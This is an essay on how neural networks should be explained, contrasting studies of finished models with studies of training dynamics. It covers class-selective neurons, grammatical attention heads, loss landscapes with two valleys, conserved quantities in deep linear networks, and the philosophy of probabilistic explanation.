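Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models change during training, applied this kind of argument to networks in her 2023 essay *Interpretability Creationism*, published in The Gradient. Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside a trained network. By "creationism" Saphra means studying only the finished network, as if it had no past. She compares this to the old European belief that a small bird was honoured to find a cuckoo's egg in its nest. That belief was hard to correct until people considered how the cuckoo's habits had evolved.

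Saphra restated the case in a 2025 Quanta Magazine interview, *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*. She says that most of her colleagues ask how a model works, while she asks why it works that way. A researcher might find a neuron that is active before a language model writes French, and increasing the neuron's activity might produce more French. Saphra argues that this doesn't explain why the model came to work that way.

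Saphra also co-wrote the position paper *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026), which calls for a science of training and describes a model as a snapshot of a process that changes over time. These works contain three separate arguments: a finished network may have leftovers from earlier in training, some of its features may have depended on earlier ones, and it doesn't show where training could have gone differently.

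### Leftovers: the case of class-selective neurons

Saphra compares leftovers in a network to the human tailbone, which has lost its original function. Her main example, which Biderman and colleagues also use, comes from networks that sort pictures into classes such as cats and cars. Each layer of such a network takes the previous layer's outputs as its inputs. A neuron is one unit in a layer, and its activation is the number it outputs for a given picture. A class-selective neuron has a much higher activation for one class than for the others, so the network may seem to recognize cats by using its cat neurons.

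Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, measured a neuron's selectivity as

(a − b) / (a + b)

where a is its average activation for its favourite class and b is its average for all the others. A neuron that averages 3 for cats and 1 for everything else scores 0.5. One that treats all classes alike scores 0, and one that responds only to cats scores 1.

Earlier researchers had switched off selective neurons in trained networks, often with little effect on accuracy. But this test can mislead, since other neurons may do the same job. It also can't show whether a network needed to learn selective neurons. Leavitt and Morcos therefore changed the training by adding to the loss a penalty that grew with the neurons' average selectivity.

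Researchers trained a network called ResNet18 with penalties of different strengths on selectivity, using 20 runs for each strength. With no penalty, average selectivity was 0.35 and the network classified 51.57% of unfamiliar pictures correctly. A moderate penalty cut selectivity to 0.22 and raised accuracy to 53.60%. A stronger penalty cut selectivity to 0.12 and left accuracy about the same as with no penalty. Rewarding selectivity instead of penalizing it made the network perform worse.

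Two other networks showed no such gain. In ResNet20, the researchers could cut selectivity by a factor of about 2.5 without affecting accuracy. In a version of VGG16, a fivefold cut lowered accuracy by half a percentage point. So all three networks had learned more selectivity than they needed, but the excess reduced accuracy in only one of them.

To study why networks learn class selectivity at all, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, followed a larger network, ResNet-50, through 90 epochs (full passes through the training images). Selectivity rose sharply in the first epoch. Over the next few epochs it fell in the early and middle layers, though not to zero, and stayed high in the last layers, which have to separate the classes.

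Switching off the selective neurons in most of the early and middle layers did more damage in the early epochs than later, although switching off randomly chosen neurons did even more damage at every stage. The researchers suggest that all the layers work in much the same way at first, so later layers can use the earlier layers' crude class signals as a shortcut.

The researchers then applied a strong penalty to selectivity in the early and middle layers, starting at different times. Networks that had the penalty from the beginning never reached normal accuracy while it stayed on. Networks that first trained without it for one to five epochs did almost as well as those that never had it. When the researchers imposed the penalty from the beginning but removed it after a few epochs, the network took more than 20 further epochs to recover.

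Biderman and colleagues summarize these findings by saying that selective neurons damage performance and are a remnant of early training. Saphra likewise says in the interview with Quanta Magazine that preventing them improves performance. In the experiments, however, moderate suppression from the start helped ResNet18, but strong suppression from the start harmed ResNet-50. The selective neurons seem to have been useful early in training and mostly unnecessary by the end.

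If anything, this makes the example more useful to Saphra. Tests on a finished network would suggest that its selective neurons had little to do with its success, even though they helped it during training.

### Features that needed earlier ones

A complex eye can evolve only in an animal that already senses light, and Saphra thinks some features of networks have similar requirements. Her essay *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg* describes a test using masked language models, which learn by filling in missing words. These models contain attention heads, which determine how much each word draws on each of the others. Some heads come to follow grammar, for instance by linking a missing verb to its subject.

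When Saphra and her co-authors followed training with three seeds, the grammatical heads appeared abruptly after about 20,000 steps, and scores on grammatical tests jumped soon afterwards. Across 25 separately trained, finished models, they found no significant correlation between how closely the heads followed grammar and how well the models did on those tests, so a researcher who looked only at finished models might conclude that the heads didn't matter.

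When the team suppressed the grammatical heads throughout training, the models stayed poor at grammar. When they promoted the heads instead, both the heads and the jump in scores appeared earlier. Neither intervention improved the models in the long run. Together, the two results are much better evidence than the order of events alone that the ability depended on the heads.

### Where training could have gone differently

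Biderman and colleagues add a practical argument, comparing much current work on AI to leaving problems on a film set for the editors to fix. When the image generator DALL-E 2 drew mostly white men for prompts such as "CEO", its developer, OpenAI, secretly added words like "Black" or "female" to users' prompts. This changed the pictures but not the model's underlying tendency.

Developers who watch training can act earlier. If a language model is starting to memorize private text, for example, they could change the data before the text is fixed in the weights. Biderman and colleagues cite evidence that checkpoints from partway through training are better than smaller, fully trained models at predicting what the final model will memorize. But predicting exactly which passages it will memorize is still an unsolved problem.

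The timing of a change can matter as much as the change itself. The penalty on selective neurons did lasting harm if it began at the start and stayed on, but almost none if it began one epoch later. Nobody could discover that difference by examining a finished network trained without the penalty.

Researchers face a related problem when they ask which training examples are responsible for a model's behaviour. Biderman and colleagues point out that the question has two versions. The first is what would usually happen if someone changed the examples, shuffled the rest and trained again. The second is how each example affected this particular model, given the order of training. An example that came late in training may have had a large effect on this model but little effect on average. Only the second version is about the actual sequence, so an answer to the first can't replace an answer to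 it.

### Does watching training reveal causes?

Seeing one feature appear before another doesn't show that it caused the other, since something else may have caused both. Saphra agrees, and says in The Gradient that causal claims require interventions. Her best reply to the objection is the interventions on grammatical heads, because they test whether changing the supposed cause changes the effect.

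Saphra argues that intervening on the finished network is not enough, because the results can mislead in two ways. Removing a leftover can do damage even though it no longer does anything useful, because it has become entangled with parts that are still in use. Conversely, switching a feature off may have no effect even though the network could not have reached its present state without it. She compares such a feature to webbing that helps an animal glide before its descendants have wings.

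But interventions during training can mislead too. A penalty on one feature may disturb many other things in a network that has barely begun to learn. Ranadive and colleagues found that strongly rewarding selectivity in the first four epochs also made the network much worse. This may be because early training needs about the usual amount of selectivity, as they suggest, or because any strong extra term in the loss is disruptive at that stage. The recovery after the penalty ends is compatible with both explanations.

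Saphra also grants that some claims need no history. People knew that eyes see long before they knew how eyes evolved. Likewise, a researcher can establish from a finished network that a certain neuron responds to a certain property, or that the network adds by carrying digits. But the researcher can't assume that the network has either feature because it is useful now.

### When every run follows the same steps

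The hardest objection for defenders of tracing the actual sequence is that much of their evidence describes what usually happens. Ranadive and colleagues averaged their results over several runs, so the early rise in selectivity was not peculiar to one network. Biderman and colleagues report that language models first learn how common single words are, then pairs of words, then triples, and that this order holds across models of different sizes and designs. An order that appears in nearly every run is itself a robust pattern, closer to a typical course of development than to the history of one particular network.

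Biderman and colleagues seem happy to accept this. They want an account of training that applies to any model the process produces, and they answer sceptics who say training is too random for theory by noting that thermodynamics and genetics deal with random processes statistically. They also recommend comparing runs with different data, which is how one would test an equilibrium explanation. So a large part of their case is for studying the process of training rather than tracing the events of one run.

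Defenders can reply that even a common order contains information that an argument about the end state leaves out. Lower final loss doesn't explain why a network has leftover neurons, so the explanation has to mention the earlier stage when they were useful. Similar changes can also recur independently even when later ones depend on earlier ones. *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion* reports that separate populations of starving bacteria evolved in strikingly parallel ways, even though many of the mutations were beneficial only because of earlier ones.

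This reply is right about leftovers, but it justifies describing the typical steps, not every step of a particular run. We most clearly need a particular run's history when runs end differently. Saphra says in the interview that small events early in training can push a model in a direction it can't recover from, but that events she expected to matter sometimes didn't. Checkpoints can help tell these cases apart, for instance by showing whether two groups of finished classifiers have settled in different places or one group is just slower. Restarting training from a checkpoint can show whether the outcome was already fixed at that point, much as Blount's replays did.

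Such evidence is often unavailable. Saphra says that companies rarely give researchers access to checkpoints, and even more rarely to multiple training runs of a large model. Some public collections, including MultiBERTs and Pythia, provide checkpoints, so researchers can still test these claims on smaller models.

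## The view that the form depends on how many starting points lead there

Perhaps neither form of explanation is right in general, and the choice between them depends on how many starting points lead to the outcome. Runs that all end alike may need an equilibrium explanation, while runs that end differently may need a causal-sequence explanation. Sober's scale from global to local equilibria suggests this, since the more local an equilibrium is, the more an explanation has to include about the starting point.

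### Systems with competing equilibria

Philosophers who think equilibrium explanations aren't causal usually have a global equilibrium in mind. Sperry objects in the research profile *Ashton T. Sperry* that explanations of social systems must deal with several competing equilibria, and that only causal information can distinguish between them.

For example, everyone driving on the left is stable, and so is everyone driving on the right, because a driver who switches alone will crash. This explains why a country has one rule for all its drivers, but not why the rule is to keep left. To explain that, we need to know how people there first came to drive, or what laws they passed. Those facts are causes by Woodward's test, because intervening on them changes the outcome. In 1967 the Swedish government switched the whole country from driving on the left to driving on the right in one morning,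 and traffic has kept right ever since.

When there are competing equilibria, an explanation of why a system reached one and not another should include its starting point and the process that followed. Sperry goes further. He thinks the equilibrium eventually becomes irrelevant as anthropology, economics and other sciences supply more causal detail, and that it adds nothing to an explanation of a particular culture's norms. He prefers simulations of many individuals, each with their own objectives, which can show why people switch from one norm to another.

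This goes too far. A history of Swedish traffic law explains which side people drive on, but not why a change made in one morning lasted for decades, or why drivers don't divide evenly between the two sides. Explaining those facts still requires knowing that each arrangement is stable.

### A loss with two valleys

A network with a single weight, θ, allows us to put numbers on this. Suppose its loss is

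L(θ) = (θ² − 1)² / 4

The loss is zero at θ = −1 and at θ = +1. Between them, at θ = 0, is a ridge where the loss is 0.25. The slope at any point is θ³ − θ, so with a step size of 0.1, gradient descent follows the rule

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − 0.1 · (θ(t)³ − θ(t))

At 0.5 the slope is −0.375, so a run that starts there moves to 0.5375 and then on towards +1. A run that starts at −0.5 moves towards −1 in the same way. A run that starts at exactly 0 stays there, but any small push would send it into one of the valleys.

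The basin of +1 is therefore every positive starting point, provided the steps are small. From a distant start, the first step can be too large. At +4 the slope is 60, so the first step carries the run over the ridge to −2, and it ends at −1. Nearly all the starts in the rest of this example are too close to the ridge for this to happen.

Suppose the training program draws the starting weight from a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean m and spread (standard deviation) s. The start is then m + s·z, where z comes from a bell curve with mean 0 and spread 1. It is positive whenever z is greater than −m/s. The share of runs that reach +1 is therefore

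Φ(m/s)

where Φ(x) is the probability that z falls below x. If m = 1.5s, the share is about 93%. If m = −2s, it is about 2%. The loss and the basins are exactly the same in the two cases, and only the recipe for choosing a start has changed.

When m = 1.5s, we can explain why a run ended at +1 by describing the valleys, the ridge and a recipe that puts most starts to the right of the ridge. This explanation leaves out the actual start but still includes causal information, since lowering m would send more runs to the left. If we add that this run started above zero, the outcome is certain. Knowing that it started at 0.2 rather than 0.6 then lets us work out how long the run took, but adds nothing about where it ended.

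When m = −2s, a run that starts above zero is still certain to reach +1, so explaining an unlikely outcome doesn't always require tracing the steps after the start. But the share of starting points that lead to +1 affects how much we lose by leaving the start out. If the share is 93%, we would expect +1 from the recipe alone, but if it is 2%, we would expect −1, so the explanation has to mention the start.

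### When noise can carry a run across the ridge

The steps matter once random differences between batches can carry a run from one side to the other. Suppose each step adds a random push with mean 0 and a spread of 0.05. Close to the ridge θ³ is negligible, so each step multiplies θ by about 1.1 and then adds the push. Early pushes have more time to grow, and one at the first step has as much effect as one 2.6 times larger ten steps later. Taken together, the pushes have roughly the same effect as moving the start by a random amount with a spread of

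0.05 / √(1.1² − 1) ≈ 0.11

A run that starts at −0.1 now ends at +1 nearly one time in five. But pushes this weak almost never carry a run back over the ridge once it is close to the bottom of a valley.

The table applies this approximation to both recipes, with s = 0.2.

| | m = 1.5s | m = −2s |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that end at +1 without noise | 93% | 2% |
| Runs that end at +1 with noise | about 91% | about 4% |
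| Of the runs that end at +1 with noise, those that started left of the ridge | about 2% | about 60% |

The bottom row supports the view that the form of explanation depends on the share. When +1 is the usual outcome, nearly every run that reaches it started on that side, so we can leave out the pushes. But most of the runs that reach +1 when it is rare started on the wrong side, and only the pushes explain how they crossed. The link isn't strict, because even under the second recipe we can explain a run that started at 0.4 without mentioning the pushes.

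Which details are worth adding also depends on what the questioner already knows. Pendergraft borrows an example from the philosopher Larry Wright, in which a candle falls on a curtain and a house burns down. Suppose candles had fallen on that curtain before, and the owners had treated it with fire retardant. They would learn less from a detailed account of the candle's fall than from hearing that a recent cleaning had worn off the retardant. Similarly, someone who already knows that a run started at −0.1 and ended at +1 will want to know which batches moved it past zero.

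Much stronger noise has the opposite effect. If it regularly pushes runs back and forth between the valleys, and training lasts long enough, half the runs end near each bottom wherever they began. If one valley were deeper, most runs would end there, again wherever they began. In either case the starting point doesn't help explain where a run ends, so an explanation should describe the valleys and the noise.

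### Three meanings of "most"

The claim that most networks of a certain kind contain a certain mechanism can mean that most starting points lead to it, that most low-loss solutions contain it, or that most observed runs ended with it. Any of these can be true when another is false, though they are easy to confuse.

Suppose we stretch the left valley so that the loss is zero everywhere from −9 to −1. About 98% of the weights with a loss below 0.01 are now on the left. But the loss to the right of the ridge hasn't changed, so if m = 1.5s and there is no noise, 93% of runs still end at +1. The few that go left stop near −1 and don't reach the rest of the flat stretch. Predicting a model's goals by counting the goals compatible with its training therefore requires some reason to think that training reaches solutions in proportion to their number.

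Observed runs can also mislead. Suppose a researcher uses the recipe with m = −2s, happens to draw a start of 0.2, and saves it. She then trains twenty networks from this one start, changing only the order of the data. With the noise described above, each run has about a 96% chance of ending at +1, so probably nineteen or twenty will. But a new start drawn from the recipe would lead there only about 4% of the time.

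The opposite can happen if researchers discard runs. Under the recipe with m = 1.5s, most runs end at +1, but if researchers keep only the networks that pass a further test, most of the ones they keep may have ended at −1. A count of observed runs is good evidence about starting points only if each run is a fresh draw from the recipe and the researchers count every run. The count is not direct evidence about how many low-loss solutions there are.

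### Can a low probability explain?

Suppose the recipe has m = −2s, there is no noise, and a run ends at +1. Does the recipe explain this, even though it gave the outcome a probability of only 2%?

The philosopher Carl Hempel thought that an explanation has to make the outcome probable, because it gives grounds, based on laws, for expecting what happened. Mellor (1976) agreed in *Probable Explanation* that it must, though he accepted most of others' criticisms of Hempel.

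Salmon and Richard Jeffrey disagreed. Sober supports them in *Contrastive Causal Explanation and the Explanatoriness of Deterministic and Probabilistic Hypotheses Theories* with an example from genetics. If both parents carry one copy of gene version A and one of version B, each child has a 25% chance of inheriting two copies of A. When a child does, the way parents pass on their genes explains it, even though the outcome was unlikely. Salmon and Jeffrey also held that such an explanation can be just as good as one that gives the outcome a high probability, a view called egalitarianism. Elitists think that high probabilities explain better, or that only high probabilities explain.

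Strevens (2000), in *Do Large Probabilities Explain Better?*, draws on the practice of physicists to defend a moderate elitism, on which low probabilities can explain but high ones explain better. Elliott recounts his argument in *Inference to the Best Explanation and the New Size Elitism*. The theory that gases consist of moving molecules at first showed only that gases could behave as we observe. Statistical mechanics then showed that this behaviour was highly probable. According to Strevens, this allowed the molecular theory to match, and later surpass, the rival theory that heat is a substance called caloric. He argues that if the size of a probability made no difference, showing that the behaviour was possible would have been enough.

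Elliott replies that egalitarians don't have to accept this. On the version held by the philosopher Peter Railton, a complete explanation has to give the correct probability. If an atom had a 10% chance of decaying in a certain period and did decay, saying only that it could have decayed leaves something out, but an explanation that gives the 10% is complete and no worse than it would have been if the true figure were 90%. This seems to be a good answer, because Strevens's history shows that physicists valued knowing the probabilities, but not that they would have valued a correct low probability less than a correct high one.

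Clatterbuck (2020), in *A Defense of Low-Probability Scientific Explanations*, argues that biology is a better test than physics, and that biological theories won support because the probabilities they gave were correct, not because they were high. In the genetic example, a theory that gave the child a 90% chance of having two A's would be no improvement, since only a quarter of such children have them.

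Skow (2013), in *The Role of Chance in Explanation*, gives a different reason for elitism, which is that a high chance explains an event by showing that it was almost bound to happen. He also argues from how we choose between theories. Suppose an atom decays quickly, and one theory gave this a high chance while another gave it a low chance. We should believe the first theory, and Skow thinks this is because it explains the decay better. But Elliott points out that an egalitarian can prefer the first theory because the decay is more probable if that theory is true.

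If we don't know which recipe produced a network's training run, finding the run at +1 favours m = 1.5s over m = −2s by about 41 to 1. But if we then learn from the code that m was −2s, an explanation that cites m = 1.5s is false, however probable that recipe would have made the outcome.

### Why this outcome and not another

Some of the disagreement disappears once we specify what we are comparing the outcome with. Sober agrees with Salmon and Jeffrey that a theory can explain an outcome even if it gives that outcome a low probability. But he argues that a theory can explain why one outcome occurred rather than another only if it makes the first more probable than the second.

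He discusses Salmon's example of an urn in which 20% of the balls are green and 80% are red. Someone draws a ball at random and it is green. The urn's contents explain why the ball is green rather than purple, since the urn has no purple balls, but they don't explain why it is green rather than red.

The recipe with m = −2s can likewise help explain why a run ended at +1 rather than +3, because the loss has a valley at +1 and only a slope at +3. But it doesn't explain why the run ended at +1 rather than −1, which is usually what someone asking about a surprising network wants to know. If there is no noise, the run ended at +1 because it started to the right of the ridge.

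Sober also points out that a fuller explanation may be less unified. Suppose someone draws 1,000 balls from an urn, replacing each one, and gets 205 green and 795 red. The contents of the urn explain why each red draw was red rather than green, but they don't explain why any green draw was green rather than red. A theory that traced the physical details of every draw would explain them all, but it might need 1,000 separate stories. Sober counts both detail and unification as virtues, so he doesn't conclude that the detailed theory is a bad explanation.

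### How often an outcome occurs, and why one run had it

Woodward (2025), in *There is no such thing as a statistical explanation*, rejects both elitism and egalitarianism. He argues that a probability, however high, never explains a single outcome. A coin's shape and the way it is tossed can explain why it has a certain probability of landing heads, but that probability doesn't explain why it landed heads this time. Similarly, quantum mechanics explains the probability that a particle will get through a barrier by showing how that probability depends on the barrier and on the particle's energy.

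Woodward's reason is that an explanation has to identify something that made a difference. If an atom's chance of decay had been different, the atom might still have decayed or it might not, so the decay doesn't depend on the chance in the way an explanation requires. He also accepts the principle, which Salmon rejected, that the same circumstances can't explain an outcome on one occasion and an incompatible outcome on another.

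The standard counterexample is paresis, a neurological disease that develops only in people with untreated syphilis, and only in about a quarter of them. A patient's syphilis seems to explain his paresis, even though the paresis was improbable. Woodward agrees that it does, because the patient wouldn't have developed paresis without syphilis, not because of the 25% probability. If there were another possible cause, and this patient had been exposed to it too, we could no longer be sure that the syphilis was responsible.

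A positive start has the same role in the two-valley example without noise, because a run that ended at +1 would have ended at −1 if it had started on the left. The start explains why this run ended at +1, though the recipe explains why about 2% of runs do. With noise, a run that starts at 0.1 is more like the patient who had been exposed to both causes. It might have reached +1 even from −0.1, since nearly one in five runs from there do. Unlike a doctor, a researcher can often check whether it would have by training again from −0.1 with the same batches in the same order.

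If 1,000 runs use the recipe with m = −2s and no noise, we should expect about 23 to end at +1. A list of the 23 starting weights would explain why those particular runs ended there, but not why there were about 23 rather than roughly 160, the number we would expect if m were −s. We need the recipe and the position of the ridge to explain the number.

Woodward is probably too strict about frequencies. He denies that probabilities explain even why most atoms in a sample have decayed, because another result was possible. But the chance that more than 100 of these 1,000 runs would end at +1 is almost zero, so the recipe seems to be a good explanation of why so few did.

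His view of single runs is harder to reject, and it also applies to the recipe with m = 1.5s. If the recipe alone explained why one run ended at +1, it would be odd that another run with the same recipe ended at −1. Elitists can say that the rare case is the only one the recipe fails to explain. But we can remove the problem by adding that the first run started on the right, without describing the path it took.

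### Is the share a fact about the system?

The most serious objection to letting the share decide the form of explanation is that the share may not be a fact about the system. With the same loss, +1 can have a share of 93% or 2%, depending on how someone draws the starting points. The share also depends on how outcomes are grouped. Counting runs with slightly different final weights as different outcomes can make every outcome rare, while counting both valleys together as "low loss" can make the outcome certain. It seems that people could get whichever form of explanation they prefer by choosing how to count.

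The best reply about the starting points is that in training, an actual program draws the initial weights, and its recipe is as much a part of the process as gradient descent. Mellor insists that the probabilities in an explanation must be objective, because what people expect doesn't explain why a coin lands tails. The 93% share meets this requirement because it follows from the values of m and s in the program, and changing those values would change the share. It doesn't matter that a computer's random numbers come from a fixed formula if Emery (2012), in *Chance, Indeterminacy, and Explanation*, is right that there can be chances even when the laws of nature fix the future.

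This reply doesn't carry over to the island herd, because no program drew its initial sex ratio, but Fisher's argument doesn't need such a program. If every starting ratio except the extremes leads to 1:1, the share of starts that lead there is 100% for any draw that avoids the extremes. The share depends on the draw only when the equilibrium is local, so an explanation that relies on the share needs to include how the starts were chosen only in that case.

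The question being asked determines how to group the outcomes. According to Sober, what a theory explains depends on which alternative outcomes are being compared. Someone who asks why a run ended at +1 rather than at −1 has already decided to ignore small differences within each valley. The share of starting points that lead to each valley is then fixed, as long as nobody changes the grouping after seeing where the runs ended.

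## What counts as the same outcome

When a loss has two valleys, each with a single lowest point, it is easy to tell whether two runs ended alike. In most networks, though, many different settings of the weights compute the same function, so two runs can reach the same function with different weights. Those runs have the same outcome if we compare functions, but different outcomes if we compare weights.

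### A network with two weights

The smallest network that shows this multiplies its input by one weight and then multiplies the result by another, so f(x) = w₂w₁x. Suppose it should return its input unchanged, which makes the target y = x, and suppose for now that every training example has x = 1. The loss is

L = (w₁w₂ − 1)² / 2

This is zero whenever w₁w₂ = 1, for example at (1, 1), (2, 0.5) and (−4, −0.25).

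A deep linear network is one whose layers only multiply and add. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013) worked out how such networks learn, and these networks have been a standard test case since. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, point out that they behave like ordinary deep networks in many ways, including depending strongly on their initial weights.

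To see where training leads, imagine steps so small that the weights change continuously, which is called gradient flow. The weights then move at the rates

dw₁/dt = (1 − w₁w₂) · w₂

dw₂/dt = (1 − w₁w₂) · w₁

The square of w₁ changes at 2w₁ times the first rate, and the square of w₂ changes at 2w₂ times the second. Both come to 2w₁w₂(1 − w₁w₂), so the difference

c = w₁² − w₂²

never changes. Call this the imbalance. The product w₁w₂ does change, at the rate

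(1 − w₁w₂) · (w₁² + w₂²)

This is positive when the product is below 1 and negative when it is above 1, so the product converges to 1 unless both weights shrink to zero. They can't both reach zero if c is nonzero. If c is zero, the weights are either equal, so their product is positive and converges to 1, or negatives of each other, so their product is negative and can rise only to zero. In the second case the weights end at (0, 0), a saddle, where the slopes are zero even though the loss still falls in some directions.

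The network therefore learns f(x) = x from every starting point except those on the line w₂ = −w₁. If the initial weights are drawn from a normal distribution, the probability of starting exactly on that line is zero, so this exception matters no more than a population with no males does for Fisher's explanation of the sex ratio.

The sum w₁ + w₂ can't change sign during training, and its sign determines whether both weights end up positive or both negative. The imbalance determines the rest, since solving w₁² − w₂² = c and w₁w₂ = 1 together gives

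w₁² = (c + √(c² + 4)) / 2

| Start | Imbalance | End | Function learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 4 | (2.06, 0.49) | f(x) = x |
| (0, 2) | −4 | (0.49, 2.06) | f(x) = x |
| (−0.1, −0.1) | 0 | (−1, −1) | f(x) = x |

We can give an equilibrium explanation of why the first network computes f(x) = x without mentioning where training started. To explain why its weights are 2.06 and 0.49, we have to mention the start, because other starts can lead to different weights, but we don't need a step-by-step history. We don't even need the exact start, since a run from (2.5, 1.5) has the same imbalance and ends at the same weights. The starts that lead to (2.06, 0.49) form a curve, which has a basin share of zero under any bell-curve recipe. So even an outcome with zero probability can have an explanation that leaves out the steps training took to reach it.

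The recipe can also make the weights themselves nearly converge. If the program draws both starting weights from a bell curve with mean 0 and spread 0.1, the imbalance is almost always tiny, and in nearly every run each weight ends within 0.02 of 1 or −1. About half the runs end near (1, 1) and half near (−1, −1).

### Conserved quantities in larger networks

The imbalance is a conserved quantity, which stays fixed throughout gradient flow whatever the data. Nguyen and Montúfar (2026), in *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow*, trace the idea to early work on deep linear networks and give the formula above for positive starts and any positive target multiple. *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models* (2018) extends it to networks with many neurons. At each neuron, gradient flow preserves the difference between the sums of the squared incoming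 and outgoing weights. This explains why trained networks often have layers of similar size. If the weights start small, the differences between layers also start small and remain so.

*Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025) gives the general version for deep linear networks, in which each pair of neighbouring layers has a matrix of conserved quantities. *Abide by the Law and Follow the Flow* (2023) shows that any other conserved quantity is a combination of the ones researchers usually report.

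These quantities don't always determine the final weights. Nguyen and Montúfar replace each of the two weights with a 2 × 2 table of weights, so that the network takes in a pair of numbers and returns a pair. This network has three independent conserved quantities, but any given values of them are shared by a family of zero-loss solutions that differ by a rotation or a reflection. The conserved quantities still determine how strongly each layer stretches its inputs, but predicting which solution a run will reach requires knowing more about the initial weights.

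### Steps of a finite size

Real training takes steps of some size η. One step of gradient descent turns w₁ into w₁ + η(1 − w₁w₂)w₂ and w₂ into w₂ + η(1 − w₁w₂)w₁. Squaring both and subtracting shows that the step multiplies the imbalance by

1 − η²(w₁w₂ − 1)²

*Neural Mechanics* (Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and Ganguli, 2020) shows that finite steps break conservation laws in this way in networks generally. *Gradient Descent Monotonically Decreases the Sharpness of Gradient Flow Solutions* (2023) gives the corresponding factor for a chain of any number of weights. For a run starting at (2, 0), the effect is small at first and grows with the step size.

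| Step size | Final imbalance | Final weights |
|---|---|---|
| Infinitely small | 4 | (2.06, 0.49) |
| 0.1 | 3.94 | (2.04, 0.49) |
| 0.4 | 3.06 | (1.83, 0.55) |

The final imbalance is now the starting imbalance multiplied by one factor per step, and each factor depends on the network's error at that step. The starting point and the step size still determine the result, but we have to work through the steps to find it.

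The step size also affects which solutions a run can settle at. *Beyond the Edge of Stability via Two-step Gradient Updates* (2022) calculates that the curvature of the loss at a solution is w₁² + w₂², which is larger when the weights are more unbalanced. Gradient descent can settle at a solution only if η times the curvature is at most 2. With η = 0.6, it can settle at (1, 1), where the curvature is 2, but not at (2.06, 0.49), where it is about 4.5. *Symmetry Breaking at the Edge of Stability via Central Flow Analysis* (Elosegui Borras and Arvanitidis, 2026) studies what happens near this limit. The weights start to oscillate, and the imbalance shrinks until the oscillation dies away. The imbalance then usually stops changing at a nonzero value.

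Under gradient descent, unlike gradient flow, even the function does not converge from almost every start. With η = 0.1, a run from (10, 0) overshoots, and the product of the weights goes from 0 to 10, then to −73, then to about −2,950. *State-Dependent Lyapunov Analysis of Rank-1 Matrix Factorization* (2026) reports a theorem by Liang and Montúfar that, for step sizes below 1, nearly all starts on one side of a certain boundary lead to zero loss and nearly all starts on the other side diverge. For step sizes above 1, almost no start leads to zero loss, and some runs settle into a cycle instead. The calculations in *The Map Behind the Flow* (2026) imply that if the two weights start equal and the step size is between 1 and about 1.24, there is a stable cycle in which the weights alternate between two values. So f(x) = x is a global equilibrium of gradient flow but only a local equilibrium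 of gradient descent, and an explanation has to include the step size and the range of starts.

This seems to carry over only partly to language models. Nguyen and Montúfar trained a small one on Shakespeare for 20,000 steps, with settings chosen to disturb the conserved quantities as little as possible. They compared the conserved differences between certain blocks of weights with the corresponding sums, which are not conserved. Many of the differences drifted less than the sums, but for one kind of block in two of the six layers, this was true only for the first 5,000 steps. Conserved quantities may therefore be a good guide only to short training runs.

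### When the order of the data matters

When steps use different examples, the final weights can also depend on the order of the data. Suppose there are thirty examples with x = 1 and one with x = 2. The slope is proportional to x², so from the same weights, a step on the x = 2 example is four times as large. In a run that starts at (2, 0) with η = 0.1, the weights end near (1.90, 0.53) if the x = 2 example comes first. If it comes last, they end near (2.04, 0.49), because the error is almost zero by then and the step barely changes them.

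Both networks compute f(x) = x, so the order makes no difference to an explanation of the function. But to explain why the first weight is 1.90 and not 2.04, we have to say when that example arrived. This is a causal-sequence explanation, though a very short one, because only one event matters.

More randomness can make the sequence matter less. If the targets contain errors, no weights fit every example, so the network is always a little wrong and the imbalance keeps shrinking. When the errors have a spread of 0.5 and η = 0.1, the imbalance halves roughly every 240 steps. After a few thousand steps, runs from (2, 0) and (0, 2) are both fluctuating around (1, 1), and the order of the early examples no longer helps explain where they are.

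*Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) finds that the imbalance also decays to zero when the noise comes from sampling the data. Adding equal random pushes to every weight would instead make the imbalance grow without limit, so the kind of noise matters as well as the amount. According to *Parameter Symmetry and Noise Equilibrium of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2024), training larger networks without a penalty on large weights leads towards a balance between the noise in the slopes of different layers, which needn't make the weights themselves equal.

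### A ladder of grains

We can usefully compare runs of the two-weight network at only two levels of detail, the weights and the function. Larger networks have more levels, and the table lists six that people use.

| Grain | Two networks count as the same if they have | They can still differ in |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | the same number in every position | nothing |
| Weights up to reordering | the same neurons in any order | where each neuron is |
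| Representations | similar internal activity for the same inputs | what later layers do with it |
| Algorithm | the same procedure for getting from input to output | which neurons carry out each step |
| Behaviour on the training distribution | the same outputs for the kinds of input they trained on | the procedure, and the outputs for other inputs |
| Behaviour off it | the same outputs for other kinds of input too | the procedure |

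Reordering matters because the position of a neuron within a layer is arbitrary. If we swap two neurons together with their incoming and outgoing weights, the network computes the same function. A layer of ten neurons has 3,628,800 possible orders, so two runs that learned the same ten neurons would almost never have them in the same order. The two-weight network has a similar redundancy, since flipping both signs turns (1, 1) into (−1, −1) without changing the function.

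The grains can't all be ranked from coarse to fine. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2026) shows that two-layer linear networks can have similar representations but compute different functions, or compute the same function with different representations. In the two-weight network, the representation is the number w₁x that passes between the layers. If we keep w₁ at 2.06 and change w₂ from 0.49 to 5, the representation stays the same but the function changes from about 1.01x to 10.3x.

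Braun and colleagues also found that networks have much less freedom if their outputs have to be robust to small random changes to the weights. In the two-weight network, for example, a random change with a spread of 0.01 in each weight moves the product w₁w₂ by about 0.021 at (2.06, 0.49) but only about 0.014 at (1, 1). The most robust choices are (1, 1) and (−1, −1). The reason two networks have matching representations may therefore be different from the reason they compute the same function.

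The last two grains can come apart even in a network that only adds. Suppose a network predicts whether a machine is faulty from a warning light and a buzzer, using the formula

a · light + b · buzzer

In training, both signals are 1 when the machine is faulty and 0 when it isn't, so the loss is zero whenever a + b = 1. Each step changes a and b by the same amount, so a − b stays constant whatever the order of the data. A run that starts at (0, 0) ends at (0.5, 0.5), one that starts at (0.5, −0.5) ends at (1, 0), and one that starts at (−0.5, 0.5) ends at (0, 1).

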